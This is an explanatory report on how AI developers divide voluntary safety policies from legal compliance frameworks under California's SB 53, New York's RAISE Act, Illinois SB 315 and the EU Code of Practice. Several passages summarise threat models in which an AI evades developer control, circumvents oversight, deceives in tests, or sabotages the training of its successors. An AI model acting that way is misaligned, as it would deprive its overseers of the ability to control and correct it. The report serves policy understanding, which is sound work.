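# Separate Legal Compliance Frameworks and Voluntary AI Safety Policies

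## Voluntary safety policies and the laws that require a published framework

Some AI developers publish two separate documents about the catastrophic risks of their models, one voluntary and one required by law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

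Anthropic may rewrite the RSP as it sees fit, but SB 53 requires the company to have a framework like the FCF, publish it and comply with it. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control of an AI system, and the company's response to a safety incident. Much of this also appears in the voluntary policies, which the California legislature had in mind when it wrote the law.

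### What a voluntary safety policy contains

A voluntary safety policy is a developer's own set of rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Usually, the developer names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and commits to particular protections if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

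The dangerous capabilities are called capability thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which METR quotes, has a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. Several policies also commit the developer to drawing out the model's full abilities during testing, since a test that underestimates them would make the model seem safer than it is.

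Safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Deployment measures restrict what users can get the model to do. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, ties both kinds to two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. The policies also contain governance rules, which specify who inside or outside the company oversees the policy and how the company will revise it.

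METR introduced the idea for these policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The twelve policies are quite uneven. All of them describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy deals largely with harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real but far less severe than those from mass-casualty weapons. A company can commit to the general idea of a safety policy but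 omit the commitments it would find most burdensome, and no outside body can make it add them.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what it requires

The California legislature gave uneven reporting by AI developers as one of its reasons for passing SB 53. In the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient to protect the public.

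SB 53 succeeded a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. Lawmakers then dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

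Whether the law applies to a developer depends on training compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

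Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". A start-up with a large enough model and $100 million in revenue would not need one, but it would still have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that set these thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

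Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in the light of those assessments;
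4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model calls for fresh disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer;
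8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. instituting internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The developer must also review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

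### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the ten subjects turn on the phrase "catastrophic risk", and the statutory definition is narrower than the everyday sense of the words. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

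- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both sufficient scale and one of three kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the 50 casualties and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. If criminals used a model to attack a bank, directed it at every step, and caused $2 billion in losses, the damage would be large enough. But the model would have acted under human direction, so on a plain reading the case would fall outside the definition unless the model also escaped somebody's control. Thousands of unrelated frauds that together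 cost $1 billion would also seem to fall outside the definition, since no single incident caused the damage.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

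### Subjects without standards

SB 53 requires a large developer to address ten subjects in its framework but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. Under the second subject, the developer must describe the thresholds it uses, but the Act sets no thresholds itself, no test that a model must pass, and no level of danger at which the developer must stop. The third-party subject is looser still, since a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but the Act does not say how much assessment is enough. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The ten subjects also do not include conditions for halting development, which eight of the twelve voluntary policies METR reviewed had. The closest is the fourth subject, which covers reviewing mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use.

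The omission was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an approach that lets companies design their own risk practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. According to the report, how detailed a framework should be is one of the choices California still faces as it implements the law. Anthropic has to comply with the law and so has an interest in this flexibility, which it counts among the law's merits in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

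A developer that writes its own standard into the published framework has a legal duty to comply with it and faces civil penalties for violations. But because developers set these standards themselves, a careless company could lawfully publish a framework that requires less than a cautious company's.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European counterpart, the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to write a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted lets the Commission enforce those duties from 2 August 2026.

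The Code has stricter content requirements than SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its thresholds. The Code's Measure 4.1, which METR quotes beside the California text, requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code still closely resembles the voluntary policies. When METR (2025) drafted a sample Safety and Security Framework for a hypothetical developer, it drew first on the Code and second on its own survey of what companies had already written.

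### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Comparisons from before March 2026 therefore describe a rather different law.

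New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework, as California does. They must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has rulemaking power. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The registration portal is open, and New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

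### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state to require a published framework when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its thresholds match California's. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, which follow California's list almost item by item. The main addition is an annual independent audit.

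The Illinois law takes effect in stages, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements begin on 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on 1 January 2028. These staggered dates largely explain why other accounts conflict. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) has the law taking effect at the start of 2027, while Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) reported that legislators had moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

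### Amendments and federal preemption

California passed two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists no amendment to SB 53 in its key takeaways, which are not presented as a complete list of the session's bills.

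A federal statute could displace all three state laws, and the Trump administration has wanted one. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome, on the principle that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement to similar effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's broader AI Act, and the state rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits.

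The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is the bill that bears most directly on SB 53. In its original form it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The three state laws cover these subjects, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would affect existing laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of this effect by preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

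Congress has not enacted any of these requirements. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026 that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 contains one provision for deferring to federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but only for the reporting of critical safety incidents. A large developer would therefore still have to publish a framework under California law.

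## How developers divide their safety documents

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework but lets the developer choose which document to use. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A voluntary policy that covered the ten subjects could fit this definition, and the developer would then need only one document, but Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second one.

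### What counts as a separate compliance framework

A developer has a separate compliance framework if it has written a document to meet a legal duty to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, has publicly identified that document as the one that meets the duty, and maintains a different document as its voluntary safety policy. The two documents may overlap heavily, since the developer's public identification is what distinguishes them.

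A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a voluntary policy or a legal compliance framework. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a "Frontier Governance Framework", but METR lists Microsoft's among the voluntary policies, while OpenAI wrote its own for legal compliance. METR also lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a voluntary policy, although its name is almost identical to the statutory term.

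The simplest alternative is a single policy that also serves as the legal framework. The developer adds whatever the law requires to its voluntary policy and declares that the result complies. The developer then has a legal duty to follow a policy it used to follow by choice. METR's sample framework has this form.

A developer could also keep one policy and attach an annex that maps it to the law. For SB 53's seventh subject, the security of unreleased model weights, the annex would cite the policy's security section. The annex would help a regulator find the commitments but would contain none of its own. The policy would still be the legal framework, because a compliance framework has to set out the developer's protocols itself.

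Some developers publish a summary of their framework and share the full text only with the regulator. A summary alone would not satisfy SB 53, which requires developers to publish the framework.

A system card, by contrast, describes a particular model or family of models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (PF). It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The PF defines the level and its safeguards, and the system card reports how OpenAI applied them to this model. Anthropic also publishes system cards, along with Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it will continue developing and deploying them.

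### Anthropic's division

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) as its legal framework, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic had earlier endorsed SB 53 and given the RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalize.

In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the FCF would be "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect the company's view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The phrase "otherwise differs" allows the RSP to depart from what the law requires without being stricter than the law.

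Anthropic has since written the division into the RSP also. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, states that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements, but it is not designed to be comprehensive". Anthropic will handle any legal duties outside the policy "through separate documents". Anthropic says it wants the RSP to concentrate on its most important measures against its highest-priority risks, rather than expand the policy for every new obligation.

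According to a footnote in the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the policy in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions like California's to "separate compliance frameworks". A single document covering both the policy and legal compliance would have to use the phrase in two senses or adopt the statutory definition throughout.

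Anthropic probably uses the FCF to comply with European as well as Californian law. The December announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the FCF's risks, but by 23 July 2026 it was listed on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about the company's safety practices. The EU Code of Practice covers manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks as intended for SB 53 and the EU rules.

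### OpenAI's division

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework (PF) "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, and that the FGF applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) states that, for California, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". OpenAI will continue to use its *Preparedness Framework* (PF) for its own approach, including practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI gives two examples of how the documents may differ. The PF may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on a legal compute threshold, so it could apply to a model too small for SB 53 to cover.

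OpenAI ties its two documents together more closely than Anthropic does. It writes that the PF and the FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the FGF's section on responsibility refers readers to an appendix of the PF for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. The FGF is still a separate compliance framework, with its own risk tiers, mitigations and procedures, but readers also need the voluntary PF for the full account of who makes deployment decisions.

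### OpenAI's framework from January to May 2026

OpenAI published the FGF almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The public record does not make clear which document OpenAI had designated under the law before then.

The best evidence comes from a dispute in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the PF, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also argued that the Midas Project had misread the PF. In the response Nolan reported, OpenAI did not object that the PF was the wrong document.

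This suggests that OpenAI regarded the PF as its legal framework at the time, but the evidence is weak because a company can rebut an accusation on the facts without conceding that the document in question is legally binding. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is also weak evidence, because OpenAI would have applied the PF to the model with or without SB 53.

The FGF does not settle the matter, because it names no earlier document that it replaces. In it, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the date the California law took effect, so the first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The first review period therefore began in January 2026, five months before the FGF existed. The PF is the document most likely to have served as the framework during those months, but OpenAI did not say so in the FGF or in the response that Nolan reported.

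### OpenAI's unpublished EU framework

OpenAI may have three safety documents. In the summer of 2025, according to CIO Dive, it signed the EU Code of Practice, which calls for a Safety and Security Framework. For the Code, OpenAI describes the FGF as "our publicly available summary of OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework". This suggests that OpenAI has a fuller framework it has not published.

| OpenAI text | Published? | Role |
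|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Yes | Voluntary safety policy |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Legal framework in California; public summary in the EU |
| Safety and Security Framework | Apparently not in full | Full framework under the EU Code |

OpenAI does not explain how the full EU framework differs from the FGF. The EU framework could be a much longer document with its own commitments, or little more than the FGF with confidential details added. If it contained a stricter test for cyber capabilities that OpenAI left out of the FGF, the public would have no way of knowing about the test, and the test would not be part of the document OpenAI has designated in California.

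OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

When announcing the FCF, Anthropic did not describe it as a summary of a longer framework. It is unclear whether Anthropic also has a fuller, unpublished text for the EU.

### Developers that appear to use one document

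Google DeepMind has kept to a single policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* contrasts this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's approach and tentatively welcomes that Google DeepMind "doesn't appear to have followed suit".

Version 3.1 contains much that a legal framework would need, such as a review at least once a year and a new section on governance. Google also knew of Anthropic's separate legal framework, the FCF, because a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites its announcement among the documents that informed the policy. The overview and the section on scope present the policy as a set of protocols for severe risks that complements the company's other safety practices, and Google DeepMind's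 website describes it similarly. Neither section designates it as Google's framework under SB 53. The conclusion that the policy also serves as the legal framework is therefore an inference from the apparent lack of a second document.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was more explicit. In the version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that the document "complies with" SB 53. METR's list from the same month still gave the name of xAI's policy as the Risk Management Framework, so the title that echoes the statute seems to have arrived with the law.

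The introduction to the next version, effective 30 June 2026, no longer contains that statement. xAI (2026) cites the EU Code for its terminology and its four main risk domains, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It refers more generally to governance practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". xAI still appears to use one document for everything, though it now designates that document for California less explicitly than it did in December.

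### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

It is less certain whether the other three companies keep separate documents. METR's December 2025 list includes a voluntary policy from each, but the list does not show whether the policy also serves as a legal framework.

There is some indirect evidence for Meta. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing makes it plausible that Meta revised its policy with the law in mind, but does not show which document Meta designated.

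Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so whether each must publish a framework depends on whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. If so, it could rely on its existing policy or write a separate document, and METR's list does not show which.

The table gives each developer's arrangement as of July 2026, with "unclear" where the evidence does not identify a legal document.

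| Developer | Voluntary safety policy | Legal document for SB 53 | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (first version September 2023; version 3.4, 8 July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Separate compliance framework |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (version 2 on METR's December 2025 list) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026); unclear before that date | Separate compliance framework, which is also the public summary of an EU framework |
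| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (first version May 2024; version 3.1, 17 April 2026) | Apparently the same document | Apparently a single policy |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 December 2025; new version 30 June 2026) | The same document, explicitly in December 2025 and apparently since | Single policy |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (on METR's December 2025 list; published or updated a fuller framework by July 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |
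| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (on METR's December 2025 list) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (on METR's December 2025 list) | Unclear | Unclear |

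## What each document covers

The compliance frameworks cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary policies, and they count smaller harms. This is true even though OpenAI designed its compliance framework, the FGF, to meet "baseline legal requirements", while Anthropic presents its voluntary policy, the RSP, as its view of best practice. The voluntary policies, however, cover more models. OpenAI's also has more definite consequences when a model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic's requires regular reports on the company's overall risk.

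The table compares the FCF, RSP version 3.4, the FGF (May 2026) and PF version 2 (April 2025). For the FCF, it relies mainly on Anthropic's own summary, which lists the framework's subjects but none of its thresholds.

| | Anthropic's FCF (legal) | Anthropic's RSP (voluntary) | OpenAI's FGF (legal) | OpenAI's PF (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation (listed by July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
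| Severe harm | Statutory definitions, according to the RSP | No figure; harms such as existential threats | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Models covered | "Frontier models" | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones | Models that Californian or EU law covers | Frontier models, whatever their training compute |
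| Internal use | Not in the summary | Models that add significant misalignment or research risk | Some cases, for risks of circumventing oversight | Includes significant agents used only internally |
| Thresholds | Tiers, not defined in the summary | Four capability thresholds | Three tiers, except for manipulation | High and Critical |
| Safeguards | Mitigations, weight security and incident response | Named protections for chemical and biological risks; goals for automated research | No deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable | Before release at High; also during development at Critical |
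| Outside review | Includes security audits | Required for some Risk Reports; yearly check of procedures | Optional | Optional |
| Reporting | Not in the summary | Risk Reports every three to six months | A report on each covered model | Results published with frontier releases |

### Risk categories at Anthropic

Anthropic's summary of the FCF lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control. Two of the RSP's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and none concerns cyberattacks, radiological weapons or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the first of these two thresholds if it can help people who have basic training make and use known weapons, and the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

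The third threshold, for misaligned AI, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how its successors are trained. The fourth threshold is automated research and development.

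Version 3.0 of the RSP, dated 24 February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks and the references to cyber operations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog. Radiological and nuclear weapons had been part of a formal threshold, CBRN-3, which required particular safeguards, while cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment".

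Anthropic gave no reason for the removals in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have decided these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. For cyber operations, this explanation works only if "catastrophic" means very severe. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026) listed offensive cyber operations among the four categories of catastrophic risk for which developers should have to test their models. The company evidently thinks the risk is serious enough for a law, but its voluntary policy sets no threshold for it.

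A model that could carry out a major cyberattack without human direction would therefore fall within the FCF's cyber category without reaching any RSP threshold. The RSP's threat models are a minimum list, so Anthropic could still discuss the danger in a Risk Report, but the RSP does not require it to.

Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments from the RSP into the FCF when version 3.0 of the RSP appeared, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of developers' safety policies. Someone who read only the new RSP could easily have concluded that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments.

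The FCF is not broader on every subject. The RSP has a separate threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's summary of the FCF does not list as a risk category. Anthropic's reason is that AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

### Risk categories at OpenAI

The FGF has four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Version 2 of the PF has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has several research categories, including nuclear and radiological risks and models that undermine safeguards, but OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for these.

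The longer list in the FGF comes largely from Europe. Its descriptions of cyber and CBRN risks match, almost word for word, those in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR drew primarily from the EU Code. The FGF's entry for loss of control combines the Code's description of people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with California law's list of autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

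Some of this breadth is in name only, since the FGF lists nuclear and radiological risks but its upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against those two, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. For now, it promises further research and work with national security experts.

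Harmful manipulation, which covers the use of models for influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion, gets even less coverage. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand, since an influence operation depends on what people do with a model over time. The argument is reasonable, but without a tier, no test result would lead OpenAI to treat a model as dangerous because of this risk. The PF does not track the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in version 2 and handles it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

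### How much harm counts as severe

The four documents differ greatly in how severe a potential harm must be before they cover it. The FGF adopts California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but OpenAI's paraphrase says "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries. An accident that killed ten people and seriously injured two hundred would meet the statutory test but not the paraphrased one. The omission probably has little effect, because OpenAI introduces the figures with "including" and elsewhere commits the FGF to covering catastrophic risks as California defines them.

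The FGF goes further than California's law in its treatment of cyberattacks. The statutory definition excludes a cyberattack that criminals direct at every step, however large the losses. The FGF's cyber category covers the risk of "enabling" large-scale attacks, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors, regardless of who directs the attack.

In the PF, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar threshold is more than a hundred times California's. An attack on hospital computers that killed 100 patients and cost $5 billion would be large enough to count under the FGF but far too small for the PF.

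The RSP gives no figure for catastrophic risk. In a footnote, Anthropic sets aside the statutory definitions and reserves the term for harms such as existential threats. The policy's only concrete comparison is in its threshold for novel weapons, which covers weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, far beyond those of the hospital attack.

Because of the footnote, Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a model's catastrophic risk was low, yet find a material catastrophic risk from the same model under the FCF. It could reach both conclusions honestly, since the first concerns the fate of societies and the second could concern an incident with 51 casualties. Anyone who quotes either conclusion needs to check which document it comes from.

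These definitions have more effect on which risks a company studies than on how it treats a particular model. OpenAI, for example, uses nearly the same capability tests for biological weapons in both documents, even though the documents define severe harm differently.

### Which models and which uses

The FGF applies to frontier models under California's law and to general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The PF could also apply to a dangerous model that neither law covers.

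Zhu reports that, under a footnote in the PF, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This assumes that a derived model is no more dangerous than its parent. The assumption is usually sensible for compression, but less obviously so for fine-tuning, which can add skills.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model. They must also cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

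The FGF covers internal use more narrowly. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" models in internal use, with respect to the risk that they circumvent oversight. This matches only part of SB 53's tenth subject, catastrophic risk from internal use in general. An employee could also misuse an unreleased model to plan an attack, and the FGF's statement of scope does not clearly cover that case. The PF, by contrast, covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier.

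### The FGF's three tiers

For each category except manipulation, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability in the FGF.

| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Reliable on complex tasks but below expert level; deceptive only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
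| 2 | Substantial help to small organizations, by removing bottlenecks to larger operations | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Roughly equal to an expert on long tasks; reliably evades detection in a variety of tests |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new attacks from a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat unaided | Better than top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it evades human control |

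Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber and CBRN correspond closely to the PF's High and Critical levels, and much of the wording is the same. One small difference is that Tier 2 for cyber refers to help for small organizations, while the PF's High level does not include that qualification. OpenAI dropped the lower levels from version 2 of the PF, so Tier 1 has no counterpart there.

The documents differ more in what happens once a model reaches a threshold. The PF ties the timing of safeguards to the level a model has reached, whereas the FGF has one general rule instead of a separate response for each tier. Under that rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it applies the rule, but a Tier 3 result does not in itself require anything more than a Tier 2 result.

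The general rule comes with some procedures. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that judgment might no longer hold. It treats one round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capabilities. It has also treated models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. These practices are useful, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, and the PF gives an outsider a clearer idea of which safeguards should be in place at what stage.

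The FGF is quite detailed on ordinary security and incident response. OpenAI lists encryption of model weights, approval by several people before access, limits on outgoing network traffic, staff screening and outside security tests. It also describes how it detects, investigates and reports safety incidents. According to Anthropic's summary, the FCF also covers both subjects, as SB 53 requires. These subjects fit better in a compliance framework than in a policy that Anthropic wants to limit to its highest-priority risks.

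### AI self-improvement

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework (PF), has a separate category for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the Critical level, AI research is fully automated. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

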